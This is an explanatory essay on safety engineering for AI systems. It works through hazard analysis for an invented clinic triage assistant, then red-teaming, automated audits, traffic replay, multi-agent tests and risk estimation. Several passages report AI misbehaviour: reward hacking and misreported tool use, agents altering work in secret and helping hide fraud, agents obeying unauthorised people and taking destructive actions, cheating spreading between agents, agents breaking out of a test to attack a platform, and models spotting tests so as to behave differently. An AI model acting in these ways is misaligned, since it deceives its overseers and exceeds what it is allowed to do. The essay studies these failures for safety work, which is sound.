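H1 and H2 can lead to death or lasting injury, and H3 violates the patient's rights. Analysts turn each hazard into a constraint by reversing it, so H1 becomes a rule that a nurse must open every urgent message within 30 minutes. They can add a second constraint in case the first fails, requiring the system to detect any urgent message left unopened for longer and limit the delay. The assistant can't do this for an urgent message it has mislabelled as routine, so the clinics will need some other check.

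In the second step, the analysts draw a *control structure*, a diagram of who or what controls what. Some arrows show control. The clinics' managers decide how many nurses are on duty, the developer sets how readily the assistant escalates a message, the assistant moves messages into the urgent queue, and the nurse advises the patient or sends help. Other arrows show *feedback*, the information each controller receives about the results.

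Leveson and Thomas note that drawing the diagram can by itself reveal a flaw. In this case, nurses complain to the developer about unnecessary alerts, but the developer may never hear about a missed emergency because the patient goes straight to hospital. A developer who relied on complaints would gradually make the assistant escalate less.

The third step is to ask how each command could be unsafe. Leveson and Thomas distinguish four ways, which the table shows for the assistant's command to escalate. This command puts a message in the urgent queue and keeps it there until a nurse opens it.

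| How the command is unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| Missing | The assistant does not escalate a prescription request that mentions a numb arm in the last line. |
| Wrong | The assistant escalates a routine request containing the word "chest" while urgent messages are waiting. |
| Too late | The assistant escalates a message about breathing trouble only after a photograph has uploaded overnight. |
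| Withdrawn too soon | The assistant removes a message about chest pain from the urgent queue before a nurse has opened it. |

The last kind applies only to commands that continue for some time. It wouldn't apply if the assistant sent the nurse a single text message, because there would be nothing to withdraw. Analysts should record an unsafe command even if a safeguard exists, since STPA is a worst-case analysis. For instance, a missing escalation belongs in the table even though a nurse is supposed to read the routine queue the next working day.

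Finally, the analysts look for *causal scenarios* that explain why an unsafe command might occur. An alert might disappear because the assistant re-sorts a conversation whenever the patient adds to it. For example, a patient with chest pain writes again to say she feels a bit better, and the assistant relabels the conversation as routine. The pain of a heart attack can come and go, so she may still be in danger. The assistant treats her latest message as a full account of her condition, which Leveson and Thomas would call a flaw in the *process model*, the controller's internal picture of what it controls.

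The same alert could also disappear if a nurse's phone shows a preview and the software marks the message as opened. The first scenario calls for a change to the assistant, but that change would not prevent the second.

### Too many alerts

The assistant can also give the right command without the nurse acting on it. Suppose the developer reacts to missed emergencies by making the assistant escalate whenever there is any doubt. In this invented version, it catches all 5,000 urgent messages a year but also escalates 5% of the other 995,000:

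alerts per year = 5,000 + (0.05 × 995,000) = 54,750

That is 150 alerts a day, or about one every ten minutes, and only about 14 of them are urgent. After a few weeks of opening ten unnecessary alerts for every urgent one, nurses may start to skim them or finish other work first. A stroke patient could then wait for hours even though the system had put them in the correct queue.

No part of this system is faulty. The assistant escalates what the developer told it to, the queue displays every alert, and the nurses behave as most people would. A test of the assistant alone would show that it missed nothing.

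An FMEA team might find this hazard by listing "nurse ignores alert" as a failure mode, but would be tempted to recommend more training for nurses. A HAZOP team could find it through the guideword "more". STPA analysts would trace it to the developer, who sets how readily the assistant escalates but receives no information about the nurses' workload.

Leveson and Thomas describe a similar mistake with a flight simulator whose brake pedals kept breaking. The pilots were pressing too hard because the simulator didn't show the slight dip of the nose that signals a real aircraft has stopped. The best solution was to change the software rather than buy stronger pedals or retrain the pilots.

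### Risk taxonomies and the hazard log

The four questions about the escalation command don't cover *which* patients the assistant misses. A *risk taxonomy*, an organised list of known kinds of risk, can help with this. An entry on discrimination might lead the developer to check whether the assistant misses urgent messages more often when people write in a second language.

Ziosi and colleagues report that taxonomies can reduce blind spots and give different teams a shared view of the risks. They also relay a warning that, without empirical data, a taxonomy can look complete when it isn't. Khlaaf criticizes lists of harms for not explaining how a harm would arise in a particular system or how to find it. A developer could work through MIT FutureTech's whole collection of AI risks and still not discover that a reassuring second message cancels an alert. It therefore seems best to use a taxonomy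 as a check after the analysis, when the developer knows the system well enough to apply the general entries.

The results go into a *hazard log*, which an organisation uses to track the hazards it has to deal with. In the clinics' log, "hazard" has its usual, wider sense.

| Hazard | How it could arise | How analysts could find it |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant labels an urgent message routine | The symptom comes at the end of a prescription request | All three methods |
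| The assistant receives only part of a message | The messaging software cuts off long texts | FMEA, HAZOP |
| Nurses skim or ignore alerts | The assistant escalates too many routine messages | HAZOP, STPA |
| An alert arrives late | The assistant waits for a photograph | HAZOP, STPA |
| An alert disappears before a nurse reads the message | The patient sends a reassuring second message | STPA |
| Nurses stop reading the routine queue | They have found nothing urgent there for months | STPA |
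| A patient waits for a reply instead of calling an ambulance | Nurses usually answer quickly | STPA |
| The assistant misses more messages from one group | The training data contain few examples from that group | Taxonomy |
| Someone reads messages without a good reason | A contractor keeps access after finishing a repair | STPA, taxonomy |

The third column shows the most direct way to find each hazard, though a good team might find any of them with any method. The log still omits the hazard of a phone maker's new autocorrect turning the name of a heart drug into an ordinary word. The phone maker is outside the system boundary, so it does not appear in the control structure and none of the questions cover it.

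### Comparing the methods

Leveson and Thomas write that in every comparison, STPA found all the scenarios that older methods found and many more, at much lower cost. Other published comparisons are less one-sided.

Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015), in *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, divided 21 students into three groups. Each group analysed a train door controller, anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision-avoidance system, using STPA for one, FMEA for another and fault trees for the third. In a fault tree, analysts start from an accident and work back through the combinations of events that could cause it.

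| Method | Share of the safety requirements reported | Share of the types of requirement covered | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| STPA | 44% | 70% | 116 minutes |
| FMEA | 33% | 60% | 94 minutes |
| Fault trees | 23% | 30% | 88 minutes |

STPA took about a quarter longer than FMEA, but the students reported slightly more requirements per minute with it. The figures in the first column add up to 100%, so they appear to show each method's share of everything the students wrote down, not how much of a common list each method uncovered. A method that led people to write more would therefore score higher even if the extra requirements were unimportant. The students also had little experience of safety analysis, so professionals might get different results.

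Sulaman and colleagues compared FMEA and STPA on a system that warns drivers of a collision and brakes if they don't respond. FMEA found 21 hazards, and STPA found 13 of them. The paper lists 11 hazards that only STPA found, though its diagram shows nine. STPA generally identified causes in more detail, especially communication errors. FMEA did as well as STPA on software hazards, which counts against ruling it out for software.

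Neither analysis identified any hazard from human error. Sulaman and colleagues suggest that the system involves little human input, yet it warns a driver who is supposed to brake. STPA allows analysts to include people as controllers, but using it doesn't ensure that they will examine what those people might do.

A better test is whether analysts identify the failures that actually happen. Shebl and colleagues compared two hospital teams' FMEAs on the use of two antibiotics with 22 incidents that staff had reported over three years. The teams had identified the type of failure in 13 of those incidents. Seven of the other nine were omitted doses, the most commonly reported failure.

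Reported incidents are an incomplete record, and 22 is a small number. But the result is worrying for the clinics, whose main hazard is also something that fails to happen. HAZOP and STPA have an advantage in finding such hazards because both explicitly require analysts to consider what happens if an action is missing. The hospital teams could also have read the incident reports before they started.

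The results of an analysis depend on who does it. AHRQ PSNet, a US patient safety site, summarises a study in which separate groups carried out FMEAs of the same process and reached different conclusions about the possible failures and their severity. One team's list may therefore be incomplete, though it can still be useful. If the clinics used two teams, each could find hazards the other missed, and a large difference between their lists would suggest that more remained to be found.

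### STPA and frontier AI

Companies that build frontier models have relied on less structured methods. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) found that the companies' safety frameworks mentioned expert workshops, internal discussions and forecasting but no systematic way of identifying hazards.

Mylius applied the four steps of STPA to a published sketch of a safety case for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company, concentrating on the hazard that confidential data might leave the company. Mylius selected four unsafe commands from a longer list and worked out how each could come about.

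Some causes were technical, such as a software bug that nobody would notice because the system didn't check whether a command had worked. Others involved people, such as a reviewer who could be talked into approving something suspicious. In one scenario, staff detected a problem but delayed shutting the system down because the research was urgent and the security team lacked the authority to insist. An expert who thinks mainly about the model could easily overlook that last cause.

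Mylius concludes that STPA can identify causes that unstructured methods may miss. This is reasonable, but the study did not test it. No expert workshop examined the same case, so nobody knows how many of these causes one would have found. The safety case was also a sketch and was not meant to be exhaustive. Mylius acknowledges that other systematic methods might have produced similar results, and recommends that companies run a trial, counting the new scenarios and recording the cost.

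Google has tried STPA on the reliability of its services. According to Mylius, two engineers working part-time for five months found defects, and finding them earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. That is a good result for so little work. However, it is easier to see how an incident could have been prevented after it has happened, and Thomas, who co-wrote Google's report, also co-wrote the STPA handbook.

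Mylius also suggests that a company worried about the cost of STPA can analyse its most serious hazards first and reuse much of the control structure for later products. Critics may call STPA subjective because it relies on judgment and produces no probabilities. Mylius replies that numerical methods can fail when an event has no precedent, so expert judgment may be the most appropriate basis for assessing frontier AI. This is a fair defence of STPA for finding hazards, but a developer must still estimate each hazard's probability some other way before comparing the risk with a limit.

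### Using language models for the analysis

Much of the work in these methods is repetitive. A system with 50 commands requires 200 questions about unsafe commands before the analysis of causes begins. Mylius argues that dividing the analysis into small, documented tasks makes it easier to give some of them to language models and to check the results.

Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA*, built free software that uses language models to help complete, manage and trace STPA analyses. They tested it on real STPA models made by engineers and researchers, and report that language models completed the tasks with high accuracy. Language models have improved considerably since then, but agreement with an existing human analysis is still better evidence that they can save time than that they can find hazards the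 humans missed.

A model's list can also discourage people from thinking further. *The Competence Shadow* (2026), on the limits of AI assistance in safety engineering, draws on research into automation bias, the tendency to trust automated advice too readily. If the developer's staff receive 40 plausible hazards in a few seconds, they may check those 40 carefully and never look for another. They could reduce this danger by making their own list before seeing the model's.

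The analysis tool can itself contribute to harm. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to such tools, treating the language model, the software that checks its output and the engineer on call as controllers. The hazards include the tool emailing a report while errors remain unresolved, and a tampered system description steering the analysis. For example, if somebody deleted the nurses from the description of the clinics, the tool might produce an analysis that looked complete but left out ignored alerts.

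### Systems without a fixed purpose

All three methods are hard to apply to general-purpose models. Ziosi and colleagues point out that engineers originally developed such techniques for bounded, deterministic systems. A HAZOP team needs a design intent, which is hard to write for a chatbot that answers questions about anything. FMEA requires parts with known functions, but nobody can state what each of a neural network's billions of numerical weights is for. STPA analysts would have to include millions of users in the control structure.

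One reply is to analyse the controls the company itself operates. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) uses STPA to derive the constraint that safeguards must always match or exceed the deployed model's capabilities. If they fall short, the system must detect this and either strengthen them or restrict the model. A company can apply this constraint without knowing every use of its product. For instance, it could ask what would happen if staff released an updated model on Monday but did not adjust the monitoring until Thursday.

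*Clear, Compelling Arguments*, published in March 2026, also defends the use of established safety methods. It accepts that many quantitative techniques may struggle with frontier AI but argues that other methods can carry over, including systematically identifying hazards. It also argues that this work should begin during development. An aircraft engine, for example, is safe because of decisions its engineers made throughout the design, and crash-free test flights are only part of the evidence.

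The paper criticises researchers who consider only catastrophic hazards. If developers give a model the wrong goal, it would be odd to call this a hazard only once it could kill thousands of people. If they record the wrong goal as a hazard and judge its severity separately, they are less likely to ignore the fault until the model is powerful enough to cause a disaster.

These replies are convincing for safeguards that the company controls and for uses it can describe. Suppose a patient asks a general chatbot about her numb arm. The company could treat advice to call an ambulance as a command and apply the four questions of STPA. The chatbot might not give the advice, or might give it so often for harmless symptoms that people ignore it. It might ask ten questions before giving the advice, or withdraw it when the patient says she doesn't want to make a fuss. The company could repeat this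 for any use it can name, but it can't use the four questions to find uses it has forgotten.

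## Testing for behaviour that nobody listed

A hazard analysis starts from a description of the system, but no description covers all the behaviour a model learns in training. An analyst using HAZOP or STPA can ask what would happen if the clinics' assistant failed to escalate an urgent message, but the control structure would not show that the assistant had learned to escalate less on busy mornings.

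A reasonable target could have this effect. Suppose the developer trains the assistant to raise the share of messages in the urgent queue that a nurse opens within 30 minutes. The assistant could improve its score by putting fewer messages in the queue whenever nurses were busy, which would leave patients with urgent conditions waiting in the routine queue. This is *reward hacking*, which *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) defines as getting a passing score by exploiting flaws in the grading.

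Training can also produce habits unrelated to the task. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* describes how its models, starting with GPT-5.1, increasingly mentioned goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. No sudden drop in a test score alerted the company to the change. While training a "Nerdy" personality for ChatGPT, OpenAI had unknowingly given high rewards for such metaphors. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, this personality accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions, and a feedback loop in training spread the habit to other modes.

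The goblins were harmless, but GPT-5.1 also developed a deceptive habit that OpenAI called "calculator hacking". The model used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for information. Jayjader, a forum user, quotes OpenAI's explanation that a bug in training had rewarded superficial use of web tools. An analyst might have listed "the model misreports its sources" as a hazard, but would probably not have predicted this form of it. Developers have to run the system and watch what it does to find such behaviour.

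### Red-teaming

In *red-teaming*, people try to make a system fail. The developer gives them access to the system and some harms to aim for, and they record which attempts succeed. The clinics could invite a nurse, a receptionist and several patients, including some who write in a second language. The nurse might know that patients often mistake heart trouble for indigestion, and the receptionist might know that some people send one message about the whole family.

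Red-teaming is useful against misuse. Ziosi and colleagues find that methods for anticipating misuse on paper are still immature. A frontier model's capabilities depend on how people prompt it and which tools they connect to it, so testers often learn more by trying combinations of prompts and tools than by discussing them.

This testing mainly takes skilled people's time. An afternoon with the assistant would take little of it, but systems that act on their own need longer tests. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which Shapira and colleagues red-teamed autonomous agents in a live laboratory for several weeks. The agents complied with people who had no authority to instruct them and took destructive actions on the systems they were using.

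Red teams find only failures that somebody thinks of provoking. A successful attempt also shows only that a failure is possible, not how common it is. If a tester needs 200 tries to describe a stroke symptom in a way the assistant misses, the developer still doesn't know how often patients write that way by accident.

### Automated auditing

Developers can hand much of this work to other models. In October 2025, Anthropic released Petri, a free tool that it has used to assess every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. A researcher writes a short instruction describing a situation to explore. An "auditor" model plays the users and simulates the tools while the model under test responds. The auditor can change its approach based on the responses, or go back to an earlier point in the conversation and try something else. A third model, the judge, scores each transcript for behaviour such as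 deception, and researchers read the most worrying transcripts.

In its first trial of the tool, Anthropic ran 111 such instructions on 14 frontier models. Some models, acting as agents inside invented companies, tried to report wrongdoing to outsiders without being asked. The researchers varied the scenarios to find out why, and found that models sometimes did this even when the supposed wrongdoing was plainly harmless, such as putting sugar in candy or dumping clean water into the ocean. Anthropic suggests that familiar story patterns influenced the models more than a consistent tendency to prevent harm did. If the test had included only real wrongdoing, the same behaviour could have looked like good judgment.

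An audit takes a researcher minutes of work, but the computing required grows with the number of conversations. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) ran 181 instructions with each of two auditor models, for 362 conversations per model tested, and had three judges score each conversation.

For the clinics, the auditor might be told to play a patient who mentions a stroke symptom while requesting a prescription. The auditor could produce hundreds of versions in an hour. But if the judge also tended to overlook the last line of a long message, it would mark the assistant's mistake as correct. So a nurse should read a sample of the conversations the judge marked harmless, as well as those it flagged.

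The rates from such audits need careful interpretation. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) used Petri to look for serious misconduct by AI agents in simulated workplaces, and found models secretly altering work they objected to and helping users conceal fraud. They ran each scenario 20 times per model, which they consider enough to show that a behaviour recurs but not to rank the models. They had also developed the scenarios by trying them on particular models, so a low rate for another model might mean only that nobody had found a version of the scenario that would make it fail.

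### Replaying real traffic

Red teams and auditors choose situations where they expect trouble. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, describes a different approach that OpenAI has tried. Researchers take a random sample of recent conversations with an existing model, remove identifying information, and cut each one off after a user's message. The new model then writes the next response. An automated audit searches the responses for unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour, and graders count the kinds already known. If OpenAI releases the model, researchers repeat the count on real conversations to see how well the earlier count predicted the result.

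The researchers analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. One comparison covered 13 cases in which the real rate of some misbehaviour had changed by at least half from one model to the next. Replay correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall in 12 of them. A more conventional test, made up of difficult prompts that had caused trouble before, was right in seven, about as many as guessing would get.

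Williams and colleagues also found that the audit would have caught calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, when OpenAI was not tracking this behaviour. This is encouraging, but they searched for it in hindsight, and it was the only new kind of misalignment they knew of in the period. It was also fairly common, so we can't infer from this one case how well the audit would find a rare behaviour.

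Forecasting the exact rate was harder. For GPT-5.4, the researchers finalised their predictions for 20 kinds of misbehaviour before looking at the real figures. Overall, replay was no more accurate than assuming that the rates had not changed since the previous model, although it did better for most of those that had changed substantially. The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, which occurred 35.2 times per 100,000 responses instead of the predicted 1.7. Most of the large errors came from differences between the test software and the real product, and the researchers have since fixed one suspected cause.

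Replay needs a record of real use, which outsiders rarely have. Williams and colleagues tried using WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, instead. They correctly predicted which of two models would behave better in about 64% of cases. An outside assessor could therefore learn something from old public data, though much less than the company could from its own.

The clinics' developer could replay last month's messages through each new version of the assistant. The clinics would have to permit this and remove patients' names. Recent messages would be best because they might contain errors that last year's would not. For example, a recent phone update might have begun turning the name of a heart drug into an ordinary word.

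A replay can't show how people will respond to a change. If the new version responded more readily to the word "chest" than the old one did, patients would discover this only after release. Some failures are also too rare to appear in a replay. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations, which a replay of 1 million would probably miss.

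Searching old conversations for signs that something went wrong can reveal other failures. OpenAI uses AI judges to find conversations in which the user's mood worsens, then check whether ChatGPT did anything that might explain it. The judges group the results by theme, so nobody has to name the failures beforehand. The clinics could look for patients who write again sounding more worried. They would still overlook a patient who gave up waiting and went to hospital, because her last message might be polite.

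### Simulation and trials in the field

Replay is harder when a model can act, because an agent that edits files or sends emails might do real damage if developers tested it on live systems. Williams and colleagues therefore had another model imitate the tools, using about 120,000 records of OpenAI employees working with Codex, the company's coding agent. They gave that model the original conversation, a copy of the code as it was at the time, examples of past tool responses and read-only access to some network services.

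In a test of the result, a detector received one real and one simulated continuation of the same task and had to pick the real one. Without the extra information, the detector chose the simulation 11.6% of the time. With all of it, the detector did so 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. However, the imitator and the detector both ran on GPT-5.4 and might have missed the same flaws. In addition, few organisations keep such complete records of their work.

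A useful simulation for the clinics would include the nurses as well as the assistant. The developer could generate a Monday morning's messages, set how quickly nurses open them, and see what happens to the queue when one nurse is ill. This costs little and puts no patient at risk. But simulated nurses start skimming alerts only if the developer programs them to, and a developer who had never thought of that would see an unrealistically tidy queue.

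A limited field trial removes the need to guess how people will behave. OpenAI first used a new model for long-running tasks inside the company, then paused this use after several incidents. Its engineers turned the failures into new tests and found that improving the model on those tests also made it behave more safely in real use. The trial exposed hazards that nobody had listed, although staff had to encounter the failures first.

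The clinics can begin more cautiously with a *silent trial*. The assistant labels every message, but the nurses don't see the labels and continue to sort by hand. The developer then compares the two sets of decisions. A doctor has to review the disagreements, because the nurses make mistakes too. Nobody saves time during the trial.

Suppose the trial covers a tenth of the clinics' messages for one month, or about 8,300 messages, of which about 42 are urgent. An assistant that misses 0.4% of urgent messages would most likely miss none of these, so a perfect result would be weak evidence of a low miss rate. The trial would be better at revealing frequent problems, such as large numbers of unnecessary alerts. It couldn't show whether nurses would stop reading the routine queue, because they would not yet be relying on the assistant. Testing that would require a second trial in which nurses used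 the labels while a colleague checked the routine queue every hour.

### Right once or right every time

With any of these methods, a developer has to decide how many times to ask each question. Most tests of AI models run each question only once. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) shows how much a single run can miss. Its 544 questions are tasks that people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 families of four close variants, and each model answered every question six times.

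The researchers calculated the chance that a model would get a whole family right on four tries at each variant, or 16 answers in all. For one question, they used:

chance that four tries are all right = ways to choose four right answers ÷ ways to choose any four of the six answers

A model that gets five of six attempts right on a variant scores 5 ÷ 15, or one third, for that variant. The family's score is the product of its four variant scores. If a model is perfect on three variants and makes one mistake on the fourth, it gets 23 of 24 attempts right, or 96%, but its consistency score is 33%.

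| Model | Right on a single try | Right on all 16 tries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |

These five models, the best of the 18 tested, got 96% to 98% right on a single try but averaged 86% when they had to be right every time. Lack of ability can't explain most of the difference, because each of the five could answer at least one variant in every family correctly. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions a model always got wrong and half from questions it got right only some of the time.

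Asking each question only once in a safety test can miss both problems. Suppose the developer tests the assistant once with the message about a numb arm from the hazard log, and the assistant labels it correctly. An assistant that mislabels that message one time in five would still have an 80% chance of passing. The developer might then cross off a hazard that would still affect one such patient in five. Repeating the test 20 times would almost certainly reveal the error.

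Repeating a test won't help if the assistant always recognises "my left arm has been numb since lunch" but never "can't feel my left arm". The developer would have to test different wordings, and it is hard to predict which will cause errors. In one family of questions about space, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same variant but made few mistakes on the other three.

Testing each message once is still a reasonable way to estimate an average miss rate from a representative sample. Testing 5,000 different messages once generally gives a better estimate than testing 500 messages ten times. Consistency matters more where a single error can undo several correct decisions, as when the assistant re-sorts a conversation after each new message. If each sorting decision is right 98% of the time and errors are independent, an urgent conversation will stay in the right queue through five messages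 only about 90% of the time.

The scores don't apply directly to everyday use, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one of several earlier models had failed. The scores also don't show that people are more consistent than models. Human volunteers answered the original questions only once, so their consistency wasn't measured, and they got 91% right, less than the best models scored on the full set.

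The errors can still help a developer decide what to test in a system like the assistant. Kelly and colleagues attribute 73% of wrong answers to visual perception, and longer reasoning helped much less with perception than with text. A developer therefore shouldn't assume that more reasoning will make the assistant reliable with photographs of rashes. In 8% of wrong answers, the model answered a familiar version of the question and missed the changed detail. The assistant could similarly miss a stroke symptom mentioned in an otherwise ordinary prescription request.

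### Groups of agents

The developer might later replace the assistant with several AI agents, one to read messages, one to examine photographs and one to manage the queue. Testing each agent alone would not show whether the group was safe.

Srinivasan and colleagues studied this with a task similar to the clinics' own. They asked Claude models to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. In some runs one agent did all the work, and in others a manager agent divided it among eight programmers. The agents had two goals, to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and to keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. They couldn't meet both, so they had to choose between saving lives and limiting costs. The test set had 28 sepsis cases among 100 patients, treatment cost $4,000 and discharge cost $500, so catching 27 cases would cost at least $1,445 per patient.

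With Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the share of sepsis cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for programs built by teams than for programs built by a single agent. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and only one to five points for the remaining two. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of any model, at three points. A developer therefore couldn't have predicted a team's behaviour from a single agent's, or even from the same team's behaviour on another task.

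The researchers think much of the gap on the sepsis task came from *diffusion of responsibility*, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. They had a model read the agents' transcripts and record whether any agent had tested the finished program, noticed harm to patients and tried to fix it. Teams did all three less often than single agents. After the researchers adjusted statistically for these differences, the single agent's advantage shrank from 24 percentage points to four. The explanation fitted the news task less well, and the study covered only Claude models.

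Having agents review one another's work did not reliably help. The best remedy was to put one agent in charge of the safety of the whole program and have the manager write down the safety requirements first. A developer would learn little about a team with these arrangements by testing one without them, so it should test the exact arrangement it plans to use.

Agents can also learn bad behaviour from each other. Vaid ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, giving them programming problems that each had one faulty test. Agents could pass that test only by cheating, which the instructions forbade. Agents running on one OpenAI model cheated 7% of the time when they worked alone. In teams with a shared record of everyone's work, 94% of those that saw that a teammate's cheat had been accepted then cheated too.

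Catching one agent's cheating gave limited protection against cheating by others. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, yet 34% of the agents who saw the rejected work also cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of those without one. Warnings from honest agents slowed the spread of cheating.

However, Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. When the agents in the large networks moved on to a second problem, all of them followed the rule. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so the results measure how readily cheating spreads once it has started, not how often it would start in ordinary use. All the tasks involved programming, but the finding is relevant to any group of agents that can see which of the others'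 work was accepted. If the clinics' agents shared a log that counted quickly closed messages as successes, one agent's shortcut could become common practice.

Tests of agents can themselves cause harm. In July 2026, OpenAI agents under evaluation acted outside their test environment and coordinated an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) covers the incident. Developers should therefore do a hazard analysis of the test itself, including what the agents could reach if its barriers failed.

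### When a model recognises a test

All these methods assume that a system behaves in a test as it would in use, but that assumption has become less reliable. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) finds that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in tests, so dangerous abilities could go unnoticed before release. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) reports that awareness of being tested has already affected the results of some behavioural tests.

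To measure how easy tests are to recognise, Williams and colleagues showed GPT-5.2 records of its own earlier work and asked whether each came from a test. It identified at least 98.9% of the records from every conventional test, mostly from obvious clues such as exam-style questions. It also classified 5.4% of real conversations as tests, often because users were trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork. In tests designed to reveal scheming, where nobody asked the model whether it was being tested, it mentioned this in its reasoning about 27% of the time.

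One response is to make tests more realistic. For Petri 2.0, Anthropic's researchers rewrote the scenarios and added a filter that sent implausible messages back to the auditor for rewriting. Together, these changes reduced the rate at which Claude models recognised a test by a median of 47%. But the researchers had also made the opportunities to misbehave less obvious, and some models overlooked them. A lower rate of misbehaviour in a more realistic test may therefore mean only that the model missed the opportunity. A later version of Petri can run tests with the same instructions and surrounding software that a model has when deployed.

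Replaying real conversations avoids most of the clues that a model is being tested. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of replayed conversations as tests, almost the same share as for real ones. Replay is probably the best available way to test behaviour in ordinary use. It works less well for rare and dangerous situations, because real conversations contain few of them and an invented one may look suspicious however carefully someone writes it.

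*Deployment Awareness* argues that a model has to recognise nearly every test to hide its misbehaviour. A model that recognised 99% of tests would still mistake about ten in every 1,000 for real use. If it misbehaved whenever it thought nobody was testing it, it would probably expose itself in one of those ten. The argument is weaker if the model misbehaves only when it is almost certain that it is in real use, or only rarely. A model this cautious would also behave well in much of its real work, but perhaps not when the stakes were highest.

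Recognising a test doesn't always improve a model's behaviour, either. In one of Lynch and colleagues' scenarios, the model that most often suspected a test also most often acted secretly against its instructions. The researchers can't tell whether the suspicion caused the misconduct. The model might have treated the scenario as a story in which an AI was supposed to rebel. If so, the test made it look more dangerous than it was.

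The clinics' assistant could behave differently in tests even if it can't detect that it is being tested. The developer's staff would probably write their test messages in full sentences, with one problem per message. A patient having a stroke may type with one hand and leave words out. If the assistant learned mainly from tidy text, it could respond well to the staff's messages but badly to the patient's.

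## Estimating risk and showing that a limit is met

Testing can reveal how the assistant goes wrong. Before releasing it, the developer also has to estimate how many patients it would harm and show that the number is below the clinics' limit. Showing this usually takes far more test messages than finding the faults did.

### From a test result to harms per year

Suppose the assistant misses 20 of 1,000 urgent messages picked at random from the clinics' records, a miss rate of 2%. The developer multiplies along the chain of events that leads from a message to a serious harm:

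serious harms per year = urgent messages per year × miss rate × probability that a miss leads to serious harm = 5,000 × 0.02 × 0.05 = 5

Another 1,000 messages might have produced 14 misses or 27, so the developer should report a range. The usual choice is a 95% confidence interval, calculated by a method whose ranges contain the true value about 95% of the time. Here the interval for the miss rate is about 1.2% to 3.1%, or about 3 to 8 serious harms a year. Although this range is wide, even its lower end is worse than the nurses' 2.5 harms a year and well above a limit of one.

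The range covers only the error from the random choice of test messages. A real clinic might have estimated the one-in-20 figure from 100 past missed messages, five of which led to serious harm. Such a small sample is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 2% to 11%. Analysts combine the uncertainty in the two estimates with *Monte Carlo simulation*, in which a computer draws a plausible value for each factor, multiplies them, and repeats this thousands of times. Simply multiplying the two highest values together, and then the two lowest, would exaggerate the uncertainty, because both estimates are unlikely to be so far off in the same direction. In this case 95% of the simulated results would fall between roughly 2 and 12 harms a year. Testing more messages would barely narrow the range, since even a perfectly measured miss rate would leave it at about 2 to 11. The developer would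 learn more by studying what happened to patients whose messages nurses had missed.

Each probability in the chain also has to apply to the cases that reach that step. The one-in-20 figure describes messages that nurses missed. If the assistant tends to overlook strokes while nurses tend to overlook infections, its misses could be more dangerous than theirs, and the calculation would be wrong no matter how many messages the developer tested.

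### What a test without failures can show

The developer improves the assistant and tests it again, and this time it misses nothing. Its true miss rate is probably not zero, so the developer needs to know how high the rate could be without showing up in the test. If the rate is *p* and the messages are independent, the chance of no misses in *n* messages is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The developer looks for the value of *p* at which a clean result would happen only 5% of the time:

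(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

*n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

*p* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*, because ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p* when *p* is small

If a system completes *n* trials without a failure, the developer can say with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*.

To meet a limit of one serious harm a year, the assistant may miss at most 0.4% of urgent messages. Showing this takes 3 ÷ 0.004 = 750 urgent messages with no misses. Only one message in 200 is urgent, so the developer has to collect about 150,000 messages of all kinds, nearly eight weeks of the clinics' traffic. Showing that the assistant matches the nurses' 1% miss rate would take 300 urgent messages, or 60,000 messages in all. If the clinics also want to show that the assistant misses no more than 1% of urgent messages from patients writing in a second language, they need 300 urgent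 messages from that group alone, but they receive only 250 a year.

Somebody also has to establish which messages were urgent. If the developer relied on the nurses' sorting, another eight or so urgent messages would be hidden among those labelled routine. An assistant trained on the nurses' decisions would probably miss the same eight, and the test would score those misses as correct. Its true miss rate could then be about 1% even though the test showed none. Doctors would have to recheck messages that both the nurses and the assistant labelled routine, which is slow because nearly all of them are routine.

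The rule also assumes that the system behaves the same way in use as it does in tests. Bengio and colleagues give reason to doubt this for models that can tell when they are being tested.

#### Good systems that fail

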